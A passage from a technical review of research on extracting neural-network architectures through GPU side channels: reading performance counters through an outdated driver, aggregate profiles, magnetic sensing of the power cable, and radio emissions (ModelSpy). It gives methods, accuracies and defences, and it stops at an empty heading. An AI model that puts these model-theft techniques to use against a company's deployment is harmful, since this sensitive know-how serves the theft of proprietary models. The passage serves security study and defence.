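Wei and colleagues tested MoSConS on three kinds of victim network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of fully connected layers with activation functions between them, and two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16. ZFNet has five convolutional layers and VGG16 has thirteen, and both have three fully connected layers. They concluded that the spy could accurately recover the structure of such networks, including the types and order of the layers and their hyperparameters.

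This went well beyond the 2018 result, which recovered one layer size in one program. The choice of victims still favours the attacker in some ways. All three networks are plain chains in which each layer feeds the next, so the order of the operations largely reveals how the layers connect. Residual networks also have connections that skip layers, and the order of operations alone does not show where a skip begins. VGG16 is an easy test of filter size because all its convolutions use 3×3 filters, so a program that always output "3×3" would make no mistakes. ZFNet is more informative because its filters vary in size.

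The attack recovers the network's architecture but not its weights, because the counters mostly reflect how much data the victim moves and what kind of work it does, neither of which depends on the weights' values.

### An older driver in the spy's virtual machine

By the time *Leaky DNN* appeared, NVIDIA had already restricted access to the counters, so an unprivileged spy on an updated machine could not have read them. Wei and colleagues got around this by running the spy in its own virtual machine, where the attacker controls all the software and can install an NVIDIA driver that predates the restriction. The victim's up-to-date driver gives no protection because it does not control what the attacker's driver allows.

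The trick works only if the attacker can choose the driver that controls access to the counters and another customer is using the same GPU. Common cloud arrangements often meet only one of these conditions. If the cloud assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the customer can usually choose the driver, but no one else is using the GPU. If several customers run containers on one server, they can share a GPU, but their containers all use the server's driver, which they cannot replace.

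NVIDIA's virtual GPU software comes closest to the arrangement the attack needs, because it lets several virtual machines share a GPU while each runs its own driver. But each driver must be compatible with the NVIDIA software that the cloud operator runs on the host server. If the operator keeps that software current, a driver from 2018 would normally be incompatible.

Drivers from before the counter restriction also do not support Ampere GPUs, which came out in 2020, or anything newer, so the older-driver trick should fail on the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips that current AI clouds mostly offer. It could still work on Volta and Turing chips, from 2017 and 2018, if an operator shares them between virtual machines and has neglected the server's software. This conclusion follows from how the drivers work, not from tests on commercial clouds, so unusual configurations may be exceptions.

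An attacker may not need an old driver if an administrator has reopened the counters to ordinary users, which is plausible on a research cluster where many people want to tune their programs. The spy would then need only an account on the cluster and time-shared access to the victim's GPU.

### Totals instead of a time series

The spy programs of 2018 and 2020 collected long series of readings. *EZClone* (2023) examined how much an attacker could learn from aggregate GPU profiles, which add up the activity of each kind of kernel over the whole run. For the toy network, such a profile might show how much time all the convolution kernels took together and how often each kernel ran, but not that pooling came after the first ReLU. An attacker who uses only these totals does not have to catch every context switch or work out where one layer ends and the next begins.

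*EZClone* identified the 36 image architectures in PyTorch's own collection, its test set, with 100% accuracy. As few as three features of the kernels were enough, because choosing among 36 possibilities takes little information. If an attacker can sort each of three features into four levels, there are 64 combinations, and the published architectures differ a good deal in depth and in the kernels they use.

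The same lack of detail limits the attack. Two networks with the same layers in a different order could have nearly the same totals, so a profile that is enough to identify a known design may be of little use for reconstructing a new one. *Leaky DNN* attempted the harder task of reconstruction, so its accuracy cannot be compared directly with a perfect score at identifying designs from a fixed list.

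*EZClone* assumes a less capable attacker than earlier work did, but the attacker still needs a way to obtain the victim's profile. The paper also describes a separate technique in which the victim unknowingly runs a malicious copy of PyTorch, whose built-in profiler exposes the architecture. This assumes much more than a shared GPU. PyTorch handles the network's weights as well as its layers, so an attacker who controls the victim's copy could probably take the whole model and would have little need for a side channel.

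## 2021 to 2022: the magnetic field of the power cable

The spy programs of 2018 and 2020 needed permission to run code on the victim's GPU. In 2021, Maia and colleagues reconstructed a network's architecture without that permission. They placed a magnetic sensor against the graphics card's power cable, sent the network one query, and worked out the architecture from the recording. They presented the attack at USENIX Security in 2022, and later researchers used it as a baseline for attacks from metres away.

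The attacker in this scenario has physical access to the computer but no access to its software. One example is a company that subscribes to a vendor's model and runs it on its own servers to keep its data in-house. The company's staff can touch the power cable, but they can't inspect the model's code or memory without tampering with the service or alerting the vendor. They can submit inputs of known size, but they don't need to know the values in them or see the network's outputs.

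### Why the field follows the workload

A busier chip needs more power, and because the card's supply voltage stays nearly constant, the card draws more current. A card drawing 120 watts through a 12-volt cable draws 10 amperes. If the load falls to 60 watts while the chip waits for the next kernel, the current falls to 5 amperes. Capacitors on the card smooth out the fastest changes, so the current in the cable tracks each kernel's overall power draw but shows little of the variation within it.

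The magnetic field around a long straight wire is proportional to the current:

$$B = \frac{\mu_0 I}{2\pi r}$$

Here $I$ is the current, $r$ is the distance from the wire, and $\mu_0$ is a physical constant. At 10 amperes and five millimetres, the field is about 0.4 millitesla, or roughly eight times the Earth's. The field halves when the current halves. A real power cable produces a weaker field because the current returns through neighbouring wires, and the field of the returning current partly cancels that of the outgoing current.

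The cancellation also makes the field fade faster with distance. Maia and colleagues assume that it falls with the square of the distance, whereas the field of a small loop falls with the cube. The drop was still steep enough that the sensor had to sit almost against the cable, though it could be anywhere along its length.

Close to the cable, the field is strong enough to measure with a sensor that costs about three dollars, not including the converter that passes the readings to a computer. The paper calls it an induction sensor, but it is a fluxgate, which measures the field itself. A plain coil responds only to changes in the field, so it would miss the steady level during a long kernel. Earlier electromagnetic attacks on neural networks used industrial probes that cost $1,500 or more and can follow much faster signals. The cheap sensor takes a reading about every 20 microseconds, which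 is fast enough for most GPU kernels. But a 100-microsecond step yields only about five readings, and very short steps were the main source of errors.

The card's power use may also be observable away from the cable. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) reports that power fluctuations at a computer's USB and HDMI ports reflect the GPU's work and were enough to identify the family of network running.

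### Why one query can be enough

Side-channel attacks on weights often need thousands of traces because a single weight barely affects the signal. A layer's type and size affect the signal strongly, and the GPU runs every layer in turn to answer a query, so a recording of one query covers the whole network.

The attacker's one query contains a batch of pictures large enough to keep the GPU busy, because a single picture would leave much of the chip idle and produce a weak signal.

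The attacker also has to know the dimensions of the input, because the reconstruction starts from the size of the first layer's input. The conference abstract by Maia and colleagues adds the batch size. The batch size isn't needed to recover the order of the steps, but it matters for the hyperparameters because a layer may take about as long to process 64 pictures with 32 filters as 32 pictures with 64 filters. An attacker who sends the query knows both the input dimensions and the batch size, but one who can only record other people's queries may know neither.

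### Labelling each moment

The first stage of the reconstruction turns the recording into a sequence of steps. Maia and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM to label every reading with a step, such as convolution or max pooling. The network resembles those used in *Leaky DNN* but reads the signal both forwards and backwards, so later steps can help identify an earlier one. For example, a short burst after a convolution could be batch normalisation or ReLU, but if a clear ReLU follows it, batch normalisation is more likely.

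To train this classifier, the attacker needs correctly labeled traces. PyTorch and TensorFlow can log when each operation starts and ends, so the attacker runs networks on their own GPU and matches the log to the recording. Because the log and the recording use different clocks, the attacker runs a short burst of heavy computation before each query and uses the resulting spike to align them.

A few rules then clean up the output by merging neighbouring segments with the same label, removing pooling that appears before an activation function, and deleting any activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it. These rules suit ordinary networks, but they could introduce a mistake if the designer had put pooling before the activation function.

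### Estimating the size of each layer

The attacker trains a separate small network to estimate each hyperparameter of each type of layer. Each network receives the duration of the layer's segment and the average signal in a series of equal windows within it, along with the same measurements for the step that follows.

A convolution can take longer because it has more filters or because its filters are wider, and the duration of the next layer helps distinguish the two. In the toy network, doubling the number of filters in the second convolution also doubles the work in the batch normalisation after it, whereas widening the filters leaves that work unchanged, as long as the output stays the same size.

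### Making neighbouring layers fit

The separate estimates usually contradict each other somewhere. One layer may appear to produce a map 28 pixels wide while the next appears to receive one 30 pixels wide. Maia and colleagues resolve such conflicts with an integer program, a method for finding the best set of whole numbers that satisfies given constraints. It minimises

$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

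where $x_i^*$ is the initial estimate of a hyperparameter and $x_i$ is its final value. The program thus changes the estimates as little as possible while making the layers fit together.

The first layer's input must match the query, and every layer's output must match the next layer's input. A convolution's output can't be larger than its input, and its filters must have an odd width. The sizes within a convolution must also obey

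$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2\beta - \gamma(k-1) - 1}{\alpha} + 1 \right\rfloor$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output widths and $k$ is the filter width. The stride $\alpha$ is how far the filter moves at each step, the padding $\beta$ is the number of blank pixels added at each edge, and the dilation $\gamma$ is the spacing between the pixels a filter reads.

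Suppose the attacker submits pictures 32 pixels wide to a network that begins with two convolutions, A and B. Both have a stride and dilation of 1, which reduces the formula to $s_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{in}} + 2\beta - k + 1$. The initial estimates are:

| Layer | Input width | Filter width | Padding | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 (known) | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 0 | 26 |

A's estimates are consistent, since 32 − 5 + 1 = 28. B's input of 30 matches neither A's output of 28 nor B's own output of 26, because a 3-pixel filter would turn 30 into 28. Changing B's input to 28 resolves both conflicts, with a penalty of $(28-30)^2 = 4$.

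A compromise of 29 is impossible because A would need a filter of even width to produce it. Keeping B's input at 30 carries a penalty of at least 9: 1 for giving A one pixel of padding, 4 for changing A's output to 30, and 4 for changing either B's filter width to 5 or its output to 28. The program therefore selects 28.

This guarantees a valid network but not the correct one. Suppose the estimates for A had been wrong but consistent, with a filter width of 3 and an output of 30, while those for B were all correct. Correcting A would carry a penalty of 8, and so would changing B to fit A's mistake. The program could then choose either network, unless later layers broke the tie.

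Stride and dilation multiply or divide other unknowns in the formula, which makes the program much harder to solve. They rarely take more than a couple of values in practice, so Maia and colleagues keep the initial estimates for both. They report that, with these two fixed, standard software easily solves problems with more than 1,000 hyperparameters.

### Accuracy by type of step

The training set had 500 networks with 4 to 512 steps each. Some were random combinations of layers, and others were variants of VGG and ResNet. Maia and colleagues tested on 64 other networks. Most were random designs with 30 to 50 layers, and the rest were smaller networks, LSTMs and four ResNets. The main results come from an NVIDIA Titan V. In another test, they trained on traces from one GeForce GTX 1080 and attacked a second GTX 1080 in a different computer.

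The table gives the F1 score for each type of step. Additions join two branches of a network, and ELU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are alternatives to ReLU.

| Step | F1, Titan V | F1, second GTX 1080 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Convolution | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Addition | 0.989 | 0.951 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| ReLU | 0.911 | 0.863 |
| Fully connected | 0.846 | 0.887 |
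| Max pooling | 0.806 | 0.751 |
| Tanh | 0.648 | 0.543 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.646 | 0.874 |
| ELU | 0.594 | 0.901 |
| Sigmoid | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| Average pooling | 0.499 | 0.900 |

The overall accuracy on the Titan V was 96.8%, but convolutions made up about three-quarters of the readings and raised this figure considerably. The unweighted average of the twelve F1 scores is only 0.79. The attack identifies long, heavy steps very reliably but often confuses short ones, especially the less common activation functions. An attacker could partly make up for this by guessing ReLU, which many image networks use.

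The sequences of steps show a similar split. For 40 of the 64 networks, the attack recovered every step in the right order. The normalised edit distance averaged 0.118 over all 64, so it must have averaged about 0.31 over the other 24. For those networks, an attacker would on average have had to correct nearly a third of the steps.

An error of that size may still leave a usable network. Maia and colleagues randomly altered steps in AlexNet, the only architecture they tried this on, and a variant at a distance of 0.28 classified 77.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the original.

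They tested the hyperparameter estimators on 1,804 convolutional layers. F1 was 0.975 for stride, 0.969 for filter width, 0.967 for input size, 0.965 for output size and 0.962 for padding. If each of the five were right 97% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all five would be right in about 86% of layers. A network with dozens of convolutions would then almost always contain mistakes, which is why the integer program matters so much. These scores describe the estimates before the program adjusts them. The paper gives no matching scores for the final values and does not list the number of filters separately.

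### Rebuilding ResNet-101

To test the whole method, Maia and colleagues reconstructed seven well-known image classifiers from traces of a Titan V, a Titan X, a GTX 1080 and a GTX 960. They then trained the copies on the same data as the originals, small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-101, the deepest, classified 91.6% of test images correctly, and its copies scored between 91.4% and 91.9%. The copies of the other ResNets and the VGG networks stayed within about two percentage points of their originals.

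This doesn't prove that the copies had the right architecture, because quite different designs do about equally well on these photographs. The original VGG-16 scored 91.0%, less than a point below ResNet-101. The AlexNet copies scored about 85% on all four cards, higher than the original's 81.7%. Such a consistent gap suggests that the copies differed systematically from the original, though a difference in training could also explain it.

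ResNets were also a fairly favourable choice, since the attack's training set contained variants of the same family. The copies were accurate only because they were trained on the original data, which a real thief might not have. The result still goes well beyond earlier electromagnetic attacks, which had handled only much shallower networks.

### Fooling the original with the copy

Maia and colleagues checked the architecture more directly with an adversarial transfer test. They crafted adversarial images on each copy and recorded how often the original misclassified them in 5,000 attempts. For comparison, they also crafted images on separately trained networks of known architecture.

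| Victim | Copy recovered from traces | Exact architecture | Best of the other known architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98–99% | 98% | 97% (ResNet-34) |
| ResNet-34 | 91–94% | 92% | 91% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-101 | 84–91% | 93% | 82% (ResNet-34) |
| VGG-11 | 62–65% | 60% | 54% (ResNet-101) |
| VGG-16 | 55–77% | 74% | 87% (ResNet-18) |
| AlexNet | 57–68% | 63% | 40% (VGG-11) |

The ranges cover the four cards. In most cases, the copies worked about as well as a network with the victim's exact architecture. The benefit to an attacker depends on the victim. It is large for AlexNet, because no other architecture got above 40%. For the smaller ResNets, guessing another ResNet would have worked almost as well. Against VGG-16, an attacker would have done better by ignoring the trace and using ResNet-18 than by using any of the copies.

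In a smaller test, Maia and colleagues downloaded four uncommon classifiers of handwritten digits, which are harder to guess and were not in the training set. For one of the two convolutional networks, images crafted on the recovered copy succeeded 88% of the time, the same as images crafted on the exact architecture. Images crafted on the other three networks succeeded at most 24% of the time. This is better evidence than the ResNet results that the method can recover a useful architecture it hasn't seen before, although four networks is a small sample.

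### When the card or its workload changes

The attacker must profile hardware that closely matches the victim's. To measure how close the match must be, Maia and colleagues trained on five cards and attacked a sixth, then repeated the test with the victim's card included in the training data.

| Victim's card | Accuracy without it in training | Accuracy with it in training |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
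| MSI 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| MSI 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| MSI 1080 | 87.1% | 91.7% |
| EVGA 1080 | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The attack worked well on each of the three 1080 cards even when that card was left out of the training data, because the data still contained the other two. It worked much worse on the GTX 960, which is from an older generation. An attacker who doesn't know the exact card could therefore train on many GPU models and hope that one of them is close to the target.

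All these tests used the same versions of the operating system, CUDA and the machine-learning framework. That probably makes the results look more robust than they would be in practice, since an update can change the kernels and so the signal. Software that fuses neighbouring steps also creates new kinds of segment, which may be missing from the attacker's training data. Maia and colleagues suggest adding traces of optimised networks to that data, which should help if the attacker can find out which software the victim might use.

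They also ran unrelated kernels on a GTX 1080 while it ran inference on the victim network. Light background work made little difference. At about 35% of the GPU's capacity, the background work produced a signal as strong as the victim's, and at 45 to 50%, the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%. They trained the classifier only on clean traces, so an attacker who also trained on noisy ones might do somewhat better. Other graphics cards in the same computer did not interfere as long as their power cables were more than seven millimetres apart.

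### What the recording leaves out

The recording does not reveal the weights, because the signal doesn't depend on the values the GPU computes. Researchers who wanted weights placed probes over the chip itself, mostly on small boards such as NVIDIA's Jetson Nano. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) point out in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* that attackers are more likely to have physical access to such boards.

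As with *Leaky DNN*, the order of the steps doesn't show which earlier outputs an addition combines. The method treats networks as chains, which is workable for a ResNet because its connections follow a familiar pattern, but less suited to a new design with complicated branches. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, leaves no trace because it isn't used during inference. Networks whose layers grow again towards the output, such as many image generators, break the rule that a convolution's output can't be larger than its input. The tested step types did not include attention, the central operation of a transformer.

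Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, criticise another assumption. Every method they examined for recovering architectures treats filters as square, although some networks use rectangular ones. A 1×4 filter and a 2×2 filter contain the same number of weights, and their traces looked very similar when the reviewers ran both on a different kind of accelerator. The timing differed slightly, so an attacker who included rectangular filters in the profiling might learn to tell them apart. The reviewers consider the usual assumptions reasonable for common networks, but those assumptions may fail when a company has an unusual architecture worth stealing.

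### Countermeasures tried on the same GPUs

Software on the computer can't detect the sensor, because the sensor doesn't change the GPU's code or operation. Maia and colleagues therefore looked for ways to weaken or obscure the signal.

The simplest defence is to limit queries to very small batches, such as a single picture, so that the GPU never reaches a steady, high load. This reduces throughput on a busy service. It also depends on the attacker having a cheap sensor, because a better one could work with smaller batches.

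A vendor could also run the network with unusual kernels that the attacker can't profile. That protects the model only while the attacker has no copy of the software to run on their own GPU.

Another option is to add decoy steps whose results the network discards. The researchers tried this with extra convolutions, normalisations and pooling. The classifier labelled the decoys correctly but could not distinguish them from steps the network used, so the reconstructed architecture was wrong. Decoys slow the network in proportion to the work they add. A fixed set of decoys might also give an attacker time to work out which steps make no sense in a real network.

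Jamming had the strongest effect. Running a GPU stress test in the background kept the chip constantly busy and completely distorted the signal. But the stress test uses more electricity, may shorten the card's life, and takes up much of the capacity that could serve paying customers.

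## 2022 to 2026: reading an architecture from metres away

The cable attack worked only within millimetres of the graphics card's power supply. In 2022, researchers showed that an antenna several metres away could pick up signals from a GPU, which they used first to identify websites and then to identify the layers of a neural network. By 2026, a system called ModelSpy could reconstruct whole architectures from such signals. These attacks don't require running code on the victim's computer or touching it, but the attacker has to get within a few metres of it and own a similar GPU for profiling.

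### A memory clock that comes and goes

Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) lowers a GPU's voltage and clock speeds when its workload is light and raises them when the workload grows. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its frequency and to the square of its voltage, so lowering both by a fifth cuts that power roughly in half. A card has a few fixed performance levels, and its memory clock usually runs at a different frequency in each. When the card changes level, the clock's radio signal jumps from the old frequency to the new one.

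In 2022, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that an antenna tuned to just one of these frequencies records a pattern that depends on what the computer is doing. They tested three AMD and three NVIDIA cards. In a computer case with a translucent side panel, every card gave a usable signal more than three metres away in almost every direction. Some cards' signals were still usable at six metres, the longest distance their office allowed. An all-metal case weakened the signal on some sides but left it readable from three metres or more on many others. A 15-centimetre plaster wall removed at most about a quarter of the signal's power, while a concrete wall of similar thickness could remove six-sevenths.

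Spreading the clock frequency leaves the signal weak at any one frequency, but its energy falls on more than 100 evenly spaced frequencies. Zhan and colleagues therefore added the signals at 120 of them. If the noise at each frequency is independent, this makes the signal 120 times as strong but the random fluctuations only about 11 times as large ($\sqrt{120} \approx 11$).

They trained a classifier on recordings of 50 popular websites taken from some positions and tested it on recordings from others. It identified the site correctly 93.2% of the time for an NVIDIA GTX 1650 six metres away, and 78.3% of the time for an AMD RX 580 in the metal case at the same distance. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. On four of the six cards, the signal also revealed when the user pressed a key, but not which one.

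Although none of this involved a neural network, one result is relevant to later attacks on networks because it shows how much the signal depends on software. Even with the same RTX 3060, classifiers trained under Linux and tested under Windows, or the reverse, were right only about 5% of the time. A classifier trained on both systems was right 64.1% of the time.

### A steady clock reveals memory traffic

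Fixing the performance level is an obvious defence because it stops the clock from switching, but a different signal appeared when Zhan and colleagues tried it on NVIDIA cards, whose driver let them fix only the highest level. This signal was a steady carrier whose strength rose and fell with how much data moved to and from the GPU's memory. On the RTX 3060 under Windows, it raised the accuracy of website identification from 63.9% to 89.1%, probably because it also showed the activity within each burst of work. The researchers didn't find this carrier on AMD cards, and they didn't identify the component that produces it.

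This second signal is the useful one against neural networks. Later in 2022, *CLAIRVOYANCE*, by Liang, Zhan and colleagues, observed that an NVIDIA card running a network usually moves to a high performance level and stays there. The switching pattern then shows little more than when the network started and stopped. But the steady level also brings out the carrier that follows memory traffic, so the attack works without the victim changing any settings.

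Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to both manufacturers. NVIDIA said it was looking for ways to reduce emissions in future products, and AMD said its engineers had found no effective fix.

### Two networks read by eye

Liang and colleagues used the memory signal to identify the layers of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, running on an NVIDIA RTX 2080. They placed their antenna two metres from the computer, first with a clear line of sight and then behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition.

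The recordings were hard to clean because the clock's frequency varies, which spreads the signal over a wider band. A filter narrow enough to remove the noise also removed parts of the signal. But the frequency varies on a repeating schedule, which an attacker can learn from another card of the same model. Reversing that variation in the recording gathers the signal back into a narrow band, and a narrow filter can then remove the noise around it.

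After this processing, the researchers could recognise some layers by eye. The signal from a convolution began with strong oscillations, followed an arc and ended in a gap, while the signal from a fully connected layer was much more even. ReLU and pooling were too brief to identify reliably, and batch normalisation looked much like addition.

They could still infer pooling from the layers around it. In VGG16, the third convolution lasted about half as long as the second. It has twice as many filters, which would double the work on an input of the same size, but max pooling between the two layers cuts the input to a quarter, so the third convolution does half the work of the second.

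To estimate hyperparameters, Liang and colleagues timed 20 types of convolution at each of two input sizes. The times often didn't match the amount of arithmetic. For one 96-pixel-wide input, moving a layer's 3×3 filters two pixels at a time instead of one cut the multiplications to about a quarter but made the layer take 2.3 times as long, probably because the library switched to a different way of computing it. An attacker therefore has to measure these times on a similar card rather than calculate them from theory. Some different layers took almost the same time, so the attacker would need several recordings to distinguish them.

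The researchers described the work as preliminary and gave no accuracy rate. They also knew which two networks they were running, so the test doesn't show how often someone without that knowledge would read a trace correctly. The method also requires a reasonable amount of work on the GPU. A single 96×96 image produced a usable signal, but the researchers couldn't tell the layers apart with a batch of three 28×28 images.

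### How ModelSpy labels a recording

Xiao and colleagues replaced the human reader with a neural network. They imagine an attacker who poses as a maintenance worker and walks the corridor outside an AI company's office with an antenna in a backpack. The attacker submits no queries and can only record emissions while the victim runs the target network.

Like Clairvoyance, ModelSpy relies on memory traffic changing the strength of the GPU's radio emissions. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern over a wide range of frequencies, even though the memory clocks of all their cards lay outside that range. They explain this by the abruptness of memory accesses, because a sudden change spreads energy far from the carrier's own frequency. In their simplified model, one sudden step in memory traffic contributes a signal at frequency $f$ of size

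$$\frac{A_m A_n}{2\pi\,|f-f_n|}$$

where $A_m$ is the size of the step, and $A_n$ and $f_n$ are the strength and frequency of one component of the carrier. Ten times further from the carrier, the contribution is a tenth as large, but a busy layer accesses memory a great many times.

ModelSpy first cleans the recording by removing sudden spikes, rescaling the trace so that strong and weak signals cover a similar range, and averaging it so that each reading represents a tenth of a millisecond. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average, or about 1,200 readings.

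The cleaned trace then goes to a transformer, a type of neural network that compares every part of a sequence with every other part. If the target network repeats the same block of layers twenty times, for example, the clear repetitions can help identify one obscured by noise. Comparing all 1,200 readings with each other would take 1.44 million comparisons, so ModelSpy first compresses every 20 readings into one step. That leaves 60 steps and 3,600 comparisons. It then restores the original resolution, using detail saved before the compression to place the boundaries between layers more precisely.

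ModelSpy next labels each reading with a layer type. Eleven small estimators, one per hyperparameter, also make a prediction for every reading, and the most common prediction within a layer becomes the final answer. Suppose a convolution lasts five milliseconds and covers 50 readings. If the filter-size estimator predicts 3×3 for 35 of them and 5×5 for the other 15, ModelSpy outputs 3×3.

Maia and colleagues used an integer program to make the sizes of neighbouring layers compatible. ModelSpy's published design has no such step, so it may produce incompatible sizes.

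### Training on memory traces

Labelled radio recordings are slow to collect because the receiver and the GPU don't share a clock, so someone has to line up each recording with the layers that produced it. However, attackers can use NVIDIA's profiling software on their own computer to log memory reads and writes along with the layer running at the time. Xiao and colleagues found that these memory traces rise and fall with the cleaned radio signal, although the details differ because other GPU activity also affects the radio signal.

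They therefore trained ModelSpy mainly on memory traces with artificial noise added, then adjusted it with a smaller set of radio recordings. The victim's computer doesn't need to run the profiler.

The data came from 2,820 architectures with 2 to 152 layers. Some were variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the text-processing transformer BERT, and others were random designs. The researchers used 2,300 for memory traces and 260 for the radio part of the training, and kept the last 260 for testing. They ran each architecture ten times on each of five consumer cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti.

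With the memory traces, the share of readings that ModelSpy labelled correctly rose from 92.5% to 97.6%, and its accuracy on hyperparameters rose from 86.2% to about 94%.

### Accuracy on unseen architectures

Across the five cards, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of readings with the right type of layer and got 94.0% of hyperparameters right. Both figures come from the 260 test architectures, with the antenna at its default distance of one metre.

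ModelSpy was least accurate on fully connected layers, batch normalisation, average pooling and addition. Fully connected layers and additions tend to be brief, and average pooling was rare in the training data. Hyperparameter accuracy was also lower for fully connected layers (84.2%) and for LSTMs (78.3%), which run as many short kernels.

Mistakes on brief layers count for more in the normalised edit distance, which averaged 0.14. The table shows how this distance varied between families of networks.

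| Variants of | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |

ResNet-101 has about 340 steps if each normalisation, ReLU and addition counts separately. A distance of 0.20 would then mean nearly 70 corrections. This distance also doesn't measure how the network's branches connect.

Hyperparameter errors also accumulate. If each value is right 94% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all forty values in a network with ten convolutions and four hyperparameters per convolution would be right only about 8% of the time. ModelSpy should therefore rarely recover a deep network exactly, though it can often produce a close copy.

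For comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained the cable attack's method on the same radio recordings, after cleaning them with ModelSpy's filters. The older method labelled 87.1% of readings correctly, with an average edit distance of 0.49. ModelSpy scored 5.4 percentage points higher without the memory traces, and the traces added another 5.1, for a total lead of 10.5.

The comparison shows only that Maia and colleagues' method works badly on a noisy radio signal it wasn't designed for. It doesn't show that ModelSpy recovers an architecture more accurately from across a room than the cable attack does from beside the cable. With their own sensor, Maia and colleagues had an average edit distance of 0.118, though on different networks and cards.

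### Distance, walls and Wi-Fi

ModelSpy's accuracy falls with distance. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), based on a press release from the South Korean university KAIST, lists the 97.6% accuracy alongside a range of six metres, so readers could easily mistake it for the accuracy at that distance.

The researchers measured the effects of distance, walls and Wi-Fi on the RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 unseen architectures for each condition.

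| Condition | Correct layer labels | Correct hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Close range, clear view | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | not stated |

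Xiao and colleagues consider ModelSpy effective up to six metres, but its accuracy drops suddenly soon after that. In open space, the signal's power falls to a twenty-fifth between one metre and five, and ModelSpy's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points over that distance. The power only halves between five metres and seven, but accuracy fell by another 44 points, probably because the signal had become too weak to stand out from the noise.

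A better antenna could extend this limit. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres away, but the researchers did not report its accuracy.

Walls made little difference, but the researchers tested them separately from long distances. Zhan and colleagues found that the combination of graphics card and concrete wall that blocked the most signal let through about a seventh of its power. Moving the antenna nearly three times further away in open space would cause the same loss. If ModelSpy's signal weakens by a similar amount, a concrete wall and a distance of five metres would probably defeat the attack together, though neither does alone.

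During the test, the Wi-Fi access point was handling a download on a band next to the one ModelSpy monitors. It noticeably reduced accuracy only when it was very close to the computer, so ordinary office Wi-Fi would probably not stop the attack.

### Fooling the victim with the recovered architecture

Xiao and colleagues also rebuilt four image classifiers from their radio signals and trained the copies on the original data. On small photographs in ten classes, the copies' accuracy was within one percentage point of the originals'. This is only weak evidence that the recovered architectures were correct, as it was for the copies from the cable attack.

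A transfer test is more informative. The researchers trained a surrogate with the recovered architecture, then crafted adversarial images by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the surrogate's error. The table shows how often these images fooled the victim. An ensemble is a group of surrogates with different architectures.

| Victim | Recovered architecture | Exact architecture | Best other architecture | Ensemble |
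|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 47% | 17% | 17% |
| VGG | 49% | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| ResNet-34 | 64% | 68% | 60% | 42% |
| ResNet-101 | 56% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| Vision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 20% | 24% |

The recovered architectures worked almost as well as the exact ones. On average, they beat the ensemble by about 23 percentage points, and by about 20 points on a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

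As with the cable attack, the benefit depends on the victim. It is large for AlexNet and the Vision Transformer, but against ResNet-101, an attacker who guessed ResNet-34 would have done as well. All five victims are published designs, and ModelSpy's training data included variants of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Maia and colleagues tried their attack on uncommon classifiers, but ModelSpy's transfer test included nothing comparable.

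### When the card or the software differs

ModelSpy works best when the attacker trains it on the same model of card as the victim's. The researchers also trained it on each card and tested it on the other four:

| Training and test cards | Average share of correct layer labels |
|---|---|
| Two different cards from the RTX 30 series | 91.6% |
| Two different cards from the RTX 40 series | 85.5% |
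| One card from each series | 70.5% |

(These averages come from the paper's grid of results. Its text lists the two same-series figures in the opposite order.) The worst pairing, training on an RTX 4060 Ti and testing on an RTX 3060 Ti, gave 60.3% accuracy. Even many errors on brief layers lower the accuracy per reading only slightly, so a reconstruction at 70% would probably be poor.

An attacker may be able to avoid this problem by first identifying the victim's GPU model and then buying the same one. Zhan and colleagues point out that different GPU models often have different sets of memory clock frequencies, which an attacker can look for by radio. However, Xiao and colleagues reported no test on a second card of the same model, so it is unclear how much small differences between individual cards would matter.

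The software affects accuracy about as much as the card does. ModelSpy labelled only 66.9% of readings correctly when it was trained on networks running in PyTorch and tested on networks running in TensorFlow, another common framework. The reverse gave 82.8%. After training on both, it scored 97.5% on PyTorch and 95.0% on TensorFlow. So a software mismatch is a serious problem only if the attacker can't get the victim's software, for instance because the victim writes its own GPU kernels.

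Some software fuses neighbouring steps, such as a convolution and its ReLU, so Xiao and colleagues added labels for the combined steps. They report very little loss of accuracy, apart from occasional mistakes on batch normalisation, but don't give a number.

Adding labels helps only with steps the attacker knows about, and every type of layer in the test networks had appeared in training. The test networks also used the same five input sizes and range of batch sizes as the training networks, and the smallest batch had 64 inputs. A service that handles one request at a time would put much less load on the GPU, and the results don't show whether ModelSpy could read the GPU's signal in that case.

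### What the language-model traces show

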